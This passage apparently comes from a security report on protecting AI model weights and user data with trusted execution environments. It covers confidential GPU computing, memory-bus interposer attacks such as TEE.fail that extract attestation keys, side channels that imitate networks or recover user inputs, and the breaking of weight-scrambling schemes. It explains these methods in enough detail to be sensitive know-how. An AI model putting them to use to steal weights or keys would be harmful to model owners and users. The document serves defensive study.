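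**Remote procedure calls** go through queues in shared memory. The driver encrypts each command, but the header and the table of message locations stay in plaintext. The table's first entry is its own address, so it is easy to recognise in a memory scan. The host can infer with high accuracy the type of any command that takes up more than one slot in the queue, because few types are that long. It might learn, for example, that the virtual machine is setting up a program, but not what the program contains.

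The host can also change the queue positions, which Gu and colleagues warn might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. They don't report carrying out such an attack, and the message counter should make the GPU reject a repeated command. The host can also write false headers for the driver to read. It is an open question whether these could exploit a driver bug like the one behind GPUBreach.

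An attacker who watches the queue could use timing to tell large memory transfers by the GPU System Processor from small ones. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of these transfers during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, which all took about the same time. These are the driver's own management transfers, while the large transfers that carry weights use the copy engines. Gu and colleagues suggest making every call take the same time or adding random delays.

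**Memory faults** expose very little. The GPU encrypts each error report, but a visible register shows when a new one arrives. Faults are rare, so Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low.

For unified virtual memory, the feature that GPUBreach depends on, the driver starts with one channel to SEC2 and uses it to create 16 pairs of encrypted channels, which carry the actual work. Commands on the first channel are readable but signed. Nothing protects its queue pointers or its semaphores, which are numbers in memory that one side changes to signal that a task is done. The host could therefore point SEC2 at a different list of commands, but SEC2 would not run any command without a valid signature.

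**Memory scrubbing** has a similar weakness. When a program frees memory, the driver sends SEC2 a signed command to overwrite it with zeros. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so it reports completion through an unprotected semaphore. In principle, a hostile host could falsely signal to the driver that the memory had been erased. The next program in the same virtual machine might then find old data, but the next customer shouldn't, because the GPU's firmware separately erases all memory when the card resets. Newer drivers have a separate pair of keys for scrubbing but use only the signing key. Gu and colleagues think the unused key may later encrypt the commands.

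**CUDA** is the most important path for a model because it carries the weights, the user's input and the GPU code. It is also the path the researchers could not assess, because the software that controls it is closed source. They recorded the software's calls to a standard encryption library and saw it fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which is consistent with the weight matrix's route described above. But they could not establish that it encrypts everything it should, such as the settings that accompany each GPU routine, and their account of this path is partly informed guesswork.

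Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the metadata as well. Their results indicate that, on the paths they could observe, NVIDIA protects the contents well but leaves enough exposed for a hostile host to follow some of the driver's activity.

### Why GPU memory stays in plaintext

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. Its HBM chips sit in the same package as the GPU, so there is no socket or cable where an attacker could insert an interposer, a small circuit that records the traffic. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside without destroying the GPU, an attack NVIDIA excludes from its threat model as highly impractical. Leaving the memory unencrypted also means that the GPU doesn't have to decrypt 140 GB of weights at every step of running Llama 3 70B.

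Access rules protect the memory instead. The firewall blocks the host, and the GPU prevents its compute units from writing plaintext outside the protected region. The operator has to reset the card before another customer can use it. NVIDIA says the GPU then locks its memory until the firmware has erased that memory, the registers and the smaller memories on the chip. Without this step, the next customer could read leftover data, as in the LeftoverLocals vulnerability.

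The H100's access controls are a weaker form of protection than encryption. An attacker who gets around the access rules of a CPU with encrypted memory may still see only ciphertext. On the H100, a flaw in the firmware or firewall could expose the weights directly, as could an attack like GPUBreach from inside the virtual machine.

Published accounts disagree about GPU memory encryption. Wang and Oswald list memory encryption among Hopper's features, which contradicts the detailed description by Gu and colleagues. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) correctly describes the H100's memory as unprotected but says its successor, the B100, encrypts HBM. No cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode, so this claim did not come from testing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also says data is encrypted in GPU memory.

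Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA, present encrypted links between GPUs as an improvement in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, but don't mention encrypted HBM. They refer in passing to keys for encrypting "GPU memories", but NVIDIA's 2023 white paper uses the same phrase about the H100, whose memory is in plaintext, so the phrase doesn't show whether Blackwell's memory is encrypted. A model owner should not assume that it is until NVIDIA says so clearly.

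The question is more pressing for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which NVIDIA has since added to the supported cards. Its GDDR7 memory is in separate chips on the circuit board, so an attacker wouldn't need to open the GPU package to reach the connections between those chips and the GPU. Soldered chips are still harder to tap than a memory module in a socket.

### Several GPUs: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

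The first general release of the mode, in 2024, allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, which was not enough for a model the size of Llama 3 70B.

NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all the GPUs in an eight-GPU Hopper server to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and each GPU, but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink. Gu and colleagues attribute this omission to performance. A physical attacker who could tap NVLink would mainly obtain activations, because each GPU normally receives its share of the weights over PCIe.

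Blackwell closes this gap. According to NVIDIA, its HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink and support the mode across up to eight GPUs.

NVIDIA also plans to remove the staging buffer. With an extension that Intel calls TDX Connect and AMD calls SEV-TIO, the CPU and GPU encrypt PCIe traffic in hardware. Once the virtual machine has verified the GPU, the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory directly. This would be faster and would reduce the risk of leaving data unencrypted, because developers would no longer have to choose what to encrypt. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the method as an option for Blackwell with compatible CPUs and software, but support was still incomplete in early 2026. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver offered only the staging buffer on both generations, and that the first parts of the new method entered the Linux kernel with version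 6.19 in February.

For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises the first trusted execution environment that covers a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, including all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A very large model could then run on dozens of GPUs without leaving the protected boundary. These are the manufacturer's own claims, and they don't cover how the rack divides its keys or whether it encrypts GPU memory.

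### Which attackers the mode stops

The mode changes the prospects of the four kinds of attacker to very different degrees.

| Position | What the mode blocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Other customers' programs on the same GPU | Timing through main memory and other parts of the server |
| Host malware | Reading or changing GPU memory, and reading PCIe traffic | Metadata, the size and timing of transfers, shutting the service down |
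| Serving malware | Nothing | Everything the serving software can do |
| Physical attacker | Reading PCIe traffic or changing it unnoticed | NVLink on Hopper, emissions from the chip, probing inside the package |

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode hinders host malware more than any other threat. Malware on an ordinary server can copy the weights in minutes, but in this mode it must first exploit a flaw in the CPU's or GPU's protection. NVIDIA does not guarantee that the service will stay available, because the host can always cut the power.

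Like any TEE, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode doesn't stop malware in the serving software from reading the data that software handles. The virtual machine also holds the GPU's keys and a plaintext copy of the weights, so the mode is only as strong as the CPU's protection. An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory doesn't need to attack the GPU, and TEE.fail, a physical attack, shows that attackers can extract secrets from encrypted main memory.

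The mode also does not address electromagnetic emissions like those BarraCUDA and Kraken measured, because the compute units still work on plaintext. Neither paper tested an H100.

Researchers have studied the side channels in confidential mode less than its encryption. A language model accesses memory in a regular pattern as it generates each token, and an attacker may be able to observe that pattern from outside the protected environment. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) says that leaks from attention, the KV cache and similar parts of language models have not yet been systematically studied in this setting.

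Co-tenants could become a greater concern if providers start dividing confidential GPUs among several customers. In 2023, NVIDIA listed assigning part of an H100 to a virtual machine as an intended use, but in August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed only modes that assign whole GPUs.

*PAGE404* (October 2026) describes a leak between MIG instances on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU and moves pages between their memories in hardware. A program in one instance could identify which of ten GPU programs a neighbour was running, with 94% accuracy, by observing which pages the hardware evicted. This worked when the neighbour used memory that the operating system had allocated. Two cooperating programs could also send each other 8,500 bits per second, with an error rate of 1.5%. The researchers reported the leak to NVIDIA, which acknowledged it. The paper does not demonstrate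 the attack against confidential mode, but encryption alone would probably not stop it, because the attacker observes where pages move and doesn't need to read them.

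## TEE.fail: reading secrets through encrypted memory

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode depends on the CPU to encrypt the virtual machine's main memory. In current server processors, encrypting the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who sees the ciphertext can tell when a value repeats, even without the key.

In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe using such repeats to extract a key that lets Intel processors prove they are genuine. They disclosed the attack in October 2025. It requires physical access to the server, but on some processors a malicious hypervisor can detect the same repeats using only software.

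### Why the same data gives the same ciphertext

The CPU encrypts each 16-byte block of data before sending it to the memory modules. A program may read any block at any time, so the CPU must be able to decrypt each block without its neighbours. To make repeated writes of the same data look different, the CPU would also need a value that changes with every write, such as a counter, and would have to store one for every block. AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX, the server version of Intel's SGX and Arm's CCA all omit this value, which saves space and time.

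The encryption does take the block's address into account. The CPU calculates a mask m from the address and encrypts the value v as:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

P is encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Because of the mask, the same value at two addresses produces unrelated ciphertexts. But the mask for each address stays the same, so writing the same value to that address again produces the same ciphertext.

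In a made-up example with blocks of only four bits, suppose the mask for one address is 0101, and P turns 0101 into 1100 and 0010 into 1011. To write 0000, the CPU calculates 0000 ⊕ 0101 = 0101, uses P to encrypt this to 1100, and stores 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001. The same steps turn 0111 into 1110.

| Write | Value | Ciphertext | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 1001 | Nothing yet |
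| 2 | 0000 | 1001 | The value stayed the same |
| 3 | 0111 | 1110 | The value changed |
| 4 | 0000 | 1001 | The first value is back |

The observer never learns P or the mask, but repeated ciphertexts can be enough to reveal a secret. Suppose a program adds the bits of a cryptographic key, one at a time, to a total that starts at zero and stays at one address. After each addition, the ciphertext changes if the bit was 1 and stays the same if it was 0. For the key 1011, the observer sees a change, no change, and two more changes. Deng, Li and colleagues call this a ciphertext side channel in *CipherH*. The observer can get the ciphertext through software or by physical means.

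### HyperTheft: imitating a network from its repeats

On AMD servers, a hypervisor could read the ciphertext of a confidential virtual machine directly. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated what a hypervisor could learn from that ciphertext about a neural network running on the CPU. Their attacker controls the host and can see the address and ciphertext of each write, but can't decrypt anything or change the software inside the virtual machine.

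A neural network writes to the same addresses repeatedly because matrix multiplication runs in nested loops. Many of the values also repeat. For example, ReLU, which many networks apply between layers, replaces every negative number with zero. The software loads the weights before the network starts, so the repeated writes come from activations and reveal the weights only indirectly.

For this reason, Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network to take a record of the repeats and produce weights for a different, usually simpler, network that does the same job as the one under attack. They did not try to recover individual weights. They trained the attacking network on networks of their own that performed other tasks. For one set of tests, they built 28 tasks from eight classes of pictures, one for telling apart each pair of classes, and then attacked a network that distinguished two classes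 they had held back.

The attacker needed to know only what kind of input the victim accepts, such as chest X-rays, and whether it outputs a category or a number. One run was enough if the victim chose between two categories, but ten categories required at least ten runs, one for each. The table gives some of the accuracy results, in per cent.

| Victim | Task | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy of the imitation |
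|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Chest X-rays, 2 classes | 90–95 | 86–89 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 photographs, 2 classes | 90–95 | 78–82 |
| Vision Transformer | MNIST digits, 2 classes | 94–98 | 91–97 |
| ResNet | ImageNet photographs, 10 classes | 90–95 | 68–73 |
| The same, with 21 imitations voting | ImageNet photographs, 10 classes | 90–95 | 91–94 |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 77% to 97% throughout, which leaves out the result of 68% to 73%. A random guess between two classes is right half the time, so 78% is modest. The voting is more impressive because it needs no further observation of the victim.

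Most of these records were simulated rather than read from encrypted memory. SEV-Step, the researchers' tool for tracking single writes on AMD servers, did not work with the firmware they needed, so they simulated it with software that logs a program's writes. They say the simulated and real records were identical for programs that ran under both. For the Vision Transformer, they used a coarser tool and assumed that only the attention layers were inside the TEE and that the attacker knew the rest of the network.

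HyperTheft gives the attacker a working substitute but not the owner's weights. It also provides little evidence about large language models. Imitating Llama 3 70B at full size would require the attacker's network to output 70 billion numbers, and nobody has tried anything like this.

### CipherSteal: recovering users' images

A later paper from the same group, *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), recovered users' input images and videos from a network in a TEE. The attacker again controls the host, and can also send the network their own images and record the repeats that each one causes.

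From these pairs, the attacker trains a network to turn a record into a rough picture h of the input. The rough picture lacks detail, because the victim discards part of the image as it processes it and the repeats reveal only part of what remains. The attacker therefore looks for the complete image x that maximises:

p(h | x) × p(x)

The first factor is the probability that x would produce the rough picture. The second is how realistic x is, according to a generative model trained on the attacker's images. An image scores well only if it matches the rough picture and looks like a real photograph or X-ray.

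The researchers attacked 13 networks in more than 100 settings and report a success rate above 90% in half of them. In one test, they checked whether the victim network gave the recovered image the same label as the original. An image can pass this test even if the generative model invented some of its details, so the attacker might correctly learn that a patient has a disease but shouldn't trust every feature of the X-ray. Here too, the researchers emulated SEV-Step in the main experiments.

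The attack also worked on a network being trained inside the TEE. A substitute network trained on the recovered training images reached over 98% agreement with the original. Leaked activations can therefore harm the model's owner as well as its users if the attacker observes the training.

### What a hypervisor can see now

AMD has since added Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen 5 server processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, it hides a confidential virtual machine's encrypted state from the hypervisor, which should stop HyperTheft and CipherSteal from getting their data through software. The problem is hard to fix on older processors because it comes from the design of the encryption. HyperTheft and CipherSteal would also apply to Intel's TDX, but Yuan and colleagues expect an attacker there to read the ciphertext by tapping the memory bus, which connects the CPU to its memory modules.

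A model on a confidential GPU is less exposed than one on a CPU because most of its activations stay in GPU memory and the encryption on the PCIe link doesn't produce repeated ciphertexts. But prompts, answers and one copy of the weights still pass through the virtual machine's main memory, where the encryption is deterministic. Neither study tested a model on a GPU.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

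Hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't stop an attacker who puts an interposer between a memory module and its socket. Researchers published two such attacks on DDR4 servers in 2025, before TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5.

WireTap uses a passive interposer, which reads memory traffic without altering it. According to Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment, the researchers slowed the memory to 1,333 million transfers per second so that a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals, could keep up. They then wrote known values to memory and recorded the ciphertext of each, building a dictionary they could use to look up values they had not written. They used it to extract the key that signs attestation statements for Intel's SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says this took less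 than 45 minutes and equipment worth under $1,000.

Battering RAM is an active attack. Its interposer changes address signals so that two addresses lead to the same location in the memory module. The CPU protects only the victim's address, so the attacker can reach the victim's ciphertext through the other one. The attacker can, for example, save an old ciphertext and restore it later. The CPU decrypts it correctly because the key and address match, and the victim continues with outdated data.

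Processors check for such duplicate addresses when they start. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that Battering RAM evades this check. Its interposer can behave normally during start-up and create the duplicates afterwards.

### Extracting a key from DDR5 memory

Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their DDR5 interposer for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded its signals on an outdated logic analyser not designed for the purpose.

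The interposer could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight modules, or 16 channels, to enable SGX or TDX. The researchers worked out which addresses belong to which module, then changed the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on the observed channel. They also repeatedly emptied the CPU's caches, because data in a cache doesn't cross the memory bus, and controlled the victim's progress so that the analyser recorded at the right moments. The attacker therefore needs root on the host as well as physical access.

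Their main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. The processor uses this key to certify the keys that sign its attestation statements, for both SGX and TDX, and Intel vouches for it with a certificate. It makes its signatures with a standard method called ECDSA, which picks a new secret number k for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

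where h is a hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Everyone who receives the signature knows r, s, h and n. Anyone who also learns k can solve for the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

To calculate r, the CPU multiplies a fixed point on a curve by k. It saves time by preparing a table of multiples, splitting k into short groups of bits, and using each group to select an entry. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 selections. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and matched each selected entry against it. Each match revealed one group of bits, so they could recover the private key from a single signature.

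The machine had all of Intel's updates and the status "UpToDate", so a verifier would trust it fully. With the machine's key, the researchers could approve their own signing keys and forge attestation statements for any software on any CPU, even without a TEE.

TEE.fail also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server. OpenSSL's code is constant-time, meaning that its timing and the addresses it uses don't depend on the key. This protects it from timing attacks but not from someone who can see ciphertexts repeat. Ciphertext Hiding didn't help either, because the interposer reads the signals outside the CPU.

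These were the library's keys, not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX keep attestation keys in main memory, so an interposer can expose them.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Interposer | Reads traffic | Redirects addresses | Reads traffic |
| Weakness it uses | Repeated ciphertext | Duplicate addresses and replayed ciphertext | Repeated ciphertext |
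| Demonstrated on | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | From $50 | Under $1,000 |

### A forged CPU report and a borrowed GPU report

A verifier checking a confidential GPU server receives signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes. The GPU's report proves only that a genuine NVIDIA card somewhere is in confidential mode. The model owner has to trust the software in the virtual machine to confirm that this card is doing the work, and the CPU's report is the evidence that the software can be trusted.

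Chuang and colleagues broke this connection in dstack, Phala Network's tool for running containers under TDX. They forged the CPU's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

So TEE.fail broke the proof that GPU encryption was in use, but not the encryption itself.

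| Protection | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Encryption of main memory | Repeated ciphertexts revealed particular keys, but the researchers did not break the cipher |
| Intel's attestation | Broken, because the attacker can sign false reports |
| NVIDIA's GPU report | Genuine, but from another computer |
| PCIe encryption and the firewall around GPU memory | Not attacked, because the applications ran without them |

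The result can be as bad for a model owner as broken encryption, because the owner's system accepts both reports as valid and sends the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

Reading the weights directly from a genuine confidential virtual machine would be much harder. A dictionary works only if the data has few likely values, and a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have 2^128 possible combinations. The attacker would do better to target the key that decrypts the model file. Chuang and colleagues did something similar on Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data in SGX. They extracted one machine's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without using the attestation keys. A model server that receives its decryption key through a similar exchange might be exposed in the same way, though the researchers did not test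 one.

### Is physical access out of scope?

Both CPU makers replied on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms the research covers, and repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for Intel's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Whether this is adequate depends on who controls the building where the server is.

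On servers rented from a large cloud provider, a co-tenant or remote intruder can't fit an interposer. The provider can, but Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That argument is convincing for the company as a whole, but less so for a bribed technician. The vendors' position is defensible here if customers understand that, although they don't have to trust the provider's hypervisor, they must still trust its staff and the physical security of its buildings.

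When the servers are on the model owner's premises, the owner can lock the room and control who enters. A dishonest employee might still bring in an interposer, among other things.

**Servers on a customer's premises.** Suppose a company installs a private model at a bank that wants to keep its data in-house. The bank has the server, root access and as much time as it likes. Intel and AMD exclude this kind of attacker from what they protect against, so the company shouldn't rely on a TEE alone to keep its weights secret. The same applies to networks that let anyone contribute a machine. The forum post quotes WireTap's advice that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted.

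An attacker can extract a key from a server at home, rather than the one meant to run the model, and use it to impersonate a TEE anywhere. This works because an ordinary attestation report identifies the processor and the software but not the location. So someone who uses an AI service through a website can't tell whether it runs in a well-guarded data centre, even if the operator says so and the report is valid.

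### Proving where a server is

Chuang and colleagues say that some services now accept only processors on a list of machines in known, secure places. Rezabek and colleagues developed a more general method, Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a separate security component that records which software a machine started and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies its TPMs. The method compares the TPM's record with the measurements in the CPU's report, so an attacker can't combine a report from one machine with a TPM in another.

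The researchers built this for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. It would need changes to work on AMD, because SEV-SNP measures software at launch but has no equivalent of the registers that TDX uses to record what loads later. It also adds a delay. Sakurai, citing the research, reports that a signed statement takes about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one.

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, uses no TPM. It relies on the unique identifier that each processor already has:

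1. The organisation that runs the server reads the processor's identifier from a certificate or report that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. A verifier checks the server's attestation report as usual, then checks that the report and the organisation's certificate refer to the same processor.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key still fails this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, and the organisation never issued a certificate for that processor. On TDX, the extra step took about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% of the time for ordinary verification. On SGX with a remote verification service, it took 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5%. The tool also supports AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, although Sakurai could test CCA only in an emulator.

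AMD can give a cloud provider a signing key for the provider's servers, and Intel lets a platform's owner certify the platform. But each method covers only that manufacturer's processors, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers.

All these methods move trust to the organisation that vouches for the machine. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's servers, and the organisation has to revoke a machine's certificate when it sells the machine. If a bank vouches for its own server room, these methods don't protect a model owner from the bank.

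Physical security is also not enough if software can extract the key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrated such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside the CPU and read out the secret from which it derives its attestation keys. A dishonest administrator who did this to a certified server could forge reports with the right identifier, and TEE Anchor would accept them.

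### Changing the encryption

A lasting fix would make the ciphertext change with every write. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did this, and Sakurai notes that it resisted such attacks. But it could encrypt at most 512 MB of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. Intel has discontinued the earlier design, partly because it was slow.

Storing an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data (an assumed design) would take up 128 GB on a server with 1 TB of memory. The CPU would also have to fetch the counters along with the data and stop an attacker from restoring old ones. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't update the encryption engine in existing processors, so any such fix has to wait for new chips.

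Some processors already offer integrity protection, in which the CPU stores a cryptographic tag with the data and checks it on every read. Intel says that this gives additional protection against duplicate addresses, as in Battering RAM, on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It shouldn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because their interposers only record memory traffic and leave every tag intact.

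Software can hide some repeats in the meantime. If a program stores a new random number in the same 16-byte block as a secret each time it writes, the whole block encrypts differently. This is practical for a few cryptographic keys. CipherH automatically searches cryptographic code for places that leak. A neural network writes activations constantly, and filling half of each block with random numbers would double the memory the activations occupy and add work to every write.

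## Slalom and partial protection: using an accelerator that is not trusted

A TEE that includes the GPU requires a recent data-centre card. Phones, laptops and older servers usually have a TEE only in the CPU, where models run very slowly. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports a 112-fold slowdown. Memory is also limited. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives 16 to 64 MB as typical for TrustZone, Arm's TEE for phones and other small devices. A language model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB.

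Several groups have therefore tried to keep a small part of the work in the CPU's TEE and send the rest to an ordinary GPU. They assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, the GPU and its memory. The attacker could be malware on a server, or the owner of a phone on which a company has installed its private model. The designs also assume that the TEE itself is secure, so they don't address attacks like TEE.fail.

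### Hiding activations with a random mask

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) is an early design of this kind. Neural networks alternate between multiplying by weight matrices and simpler non-linear steps such as ReLU. In the image classifier VGG16, the non-linear steps make up about 1.5% of the computation on a CPU. Slalom runs the non-linear steps in the TEE and sends every matrix multiplication to the GPU.

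To hide the activations x from the GPU, the TEE adds a list of random numbers r, called a mask, and sends x + r. The GPU multiplies this by the weights W and returns the result. If the TEE has calculated rW in advance, it can recover the answer with a subtraction:

(x + r)W − rW = xW

Slalom turns all the numbers into integers by multiplying them by 256 and rounding. It then works modulo the prime 16,777,213, which means that numbers wrap around to zero when they reach it, like the hours on a clock. Here is a small example modulo 31, with x = (3, 5) and these weights:

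| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 3 |

1. The TEE picks r = (20, 29) and calculates rW = (156, 107), which is (1, 14) modulo 31.
2. It sends x + r = (23, 34), or (23, 3) modulo 31.
3. The GPU multiplies this by W and gets (58, 32), or (27, 1).
4. The TEE subtracts (1, 14) and gets (26, −13), or (26, 18).

This equals xW, since 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26 and 3 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 18. The message (23, 3) gives the GPU no information about x, because every possible x would produce it for some r, and all values of r are equally likely.

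The TEE can use each mask only once. If it added the same r to two activations, an attacker could subtract one message from the other and learn the difference between the activations. The TEE therefore has to calculate a new rW for every input, which takes as much work as the multiplication it sends to the GPU. Slalom does this work in advance, while the TEE is idle, and stores the encrypted results outside the TEE. This suits a service with quiet periods better than one that is always busy.

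### Freivalds' check

A hostile GPU could also return a wrong answer. Slalom catches this with a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the TEE sends a batch of activations X and the GPU claims that Y = XW. The TEE picks a random vector s and tests whether

Ys = X(Ws)

If Y is correct, the two sides are always equal. The test takes little computation because it multiplies matrices only by vectors. For two n × n matrices, it takes 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for calculating XW by the usual method. With n = 2,048, the test takes about 13 million multiplications instead of 8.6 billion.

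For the same W and a batch of two inputs, (3, 5) and (1, 2), the correct Y has the rows (26, 18) and (10, 7), but the GPU returns 19 instead of 18. If the TEE has picked s = (1, 2), then Ws = (4, 10) and X(Ws) = (62, 24). The GPU's answer gives Ys = (64, 24), so the TEE rejects it.

The TEE would have missed the error if the second number in s had been 0. Several errors can also cancel out for some choices of s. If the TEE picks each entry of s from N possible values, the chance that it misses a wrong Y is at most 1 in N. Slalom uses about a million values and runs the test twice, so the chance is below 1 in a trillion for each layer. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh calculate a chance of less than 1 in 22 billion that the TEE misses any error by the GPU.

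Because the weights stay fixed, the TEE can calculate Ws once and store it. The TEE then no longer needs the weights, which cuts the memory for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. But s has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could choose errors that cancel out.

The check tests the result of a multiplication, so it should catch errors whatever their cause, including those from weights that malware has altered in GPU memory and from GPUBreach's change to the cuBLAS code.

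### Slalom's speed and what it exposes

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop Intel CPU with SGX and an NVIDIA Titan Xp. The table shows how many times faster Slalom was than running the whole model in SGX.

| Network | Results checked | Results checked and activations hidden |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 | Not reported |
| MobileNet, with fewer non-linear steps | 6.4 | 4.1 |
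| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 | 4.4–9.0 |

The paper's summary gives ranges of 6 to 20 and 4 to 11, which leave out the standard MobileNet. The last column excludes the time to prepare masks. For the ResNets, the program also used placeholders instead of real values of rW, so the test measured speed but didn't produce correct private results.

An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as SGX, so Slalom ran at less than half the GPU's speed in every test. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes Slalom's throughput as close to an unprotected GPU's, which these figures don't support.

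Slalom doesn't hide the weights from the GPU, so whoever controls the GPU can copy the model. Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom for cases where this doesn't matter, such as a public model or a cloud company running its own model on a customer's data. It doesn't help a company keep its weights secret when its model runs on somebody else's phone.

### Keeping selected layers in the TEE

One way to hide part of a model is to keep some layers inside the TEE and run the others on the GPU, as DarkneTZ does with TrustZone. The attacker gets the exposed layers but can only send inputs to the hidden ones and observe the results. The aim is to leave the attacker no option but to train a copy from the model's answers, which is slower and less accurate than starting from its weights.

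In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues showed that the exposed layers can help an attacker approximate the private model. Companies often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it further on private data. An attacker can download the public model and combine its layers with the exposed ones to fill in for those that are hidden. The combined model is already close to the private model, and training it on some of the private model's answers brings it closer.

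The researchers proposed a different design, TEESlice, which separates the private weights before training. It leaves the public model unchanged, adds small private parts to it and trains only those. The TEE runs the private parts and the GPU runs the public model, whose weights the attacker could have downloaded anyway. But a company has to build its model this way from the start, because TEESlice can't protect a finished model whose private training has already changed every layer.

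### Scrambling weights

Other designs let the GPU hold all the weights in scrambled form. The TEE puts the columns of each weight matrix in a secret order and multiplies each column by a secret number. In the example above, it could multiply column 1 by 3 and column 2 by 2, then swap them, so the GPU receives the columns (2, 6) and (6, 12).

For the input (3, 5), the GPU now returns (36, 78). The TEE divides the first number by 2 and the second by 3, then swaps them to get the correct answer, (26, 18). This takes only one division per output, however long the columns are.

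*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that scaling changes a column's length but not its direction. In the exposed column (2, 6), the second number is three times the first, as it was in the original (1, 3). Suppose the company fine-tuned a public model whose columns were (2.1, 3.9) and (0.9, 3.1). Their ratios are about 1.9 and 3.4, so the exposed column probably came from the second one. False matches are much less likely with real columns, which contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

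Their attack, ArrowMatch, matches all the columns this way to recover the secret order. It then estimates the original lengths from the victim's answers to some queries. The group reported that five widely used schemes had this weakness.

They also proposed a repair called ArrowCloak. Before reordering the columns, the TEE adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each:

new column = p × old column + q × v

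The numbers p and q differ from column to column. Adding v changes the direction, so ArrowMatch no longer works well. The TEE can undo the change with only one extra product, the input times v.

### How ArrowCloak failed

In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak too. Every column contains some amount of the same vector v, so the columns vary most along its direction. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, works in four steps:

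1. It finds the direction in which the exposed columns vary most.
2. It removes that direction from both the exposed columns and those of the public model.
3. It matches the remaining parts one to one, as ArrowMatch did.
4. It estimates p and the amount of v in each column, then reverses the scrambling.

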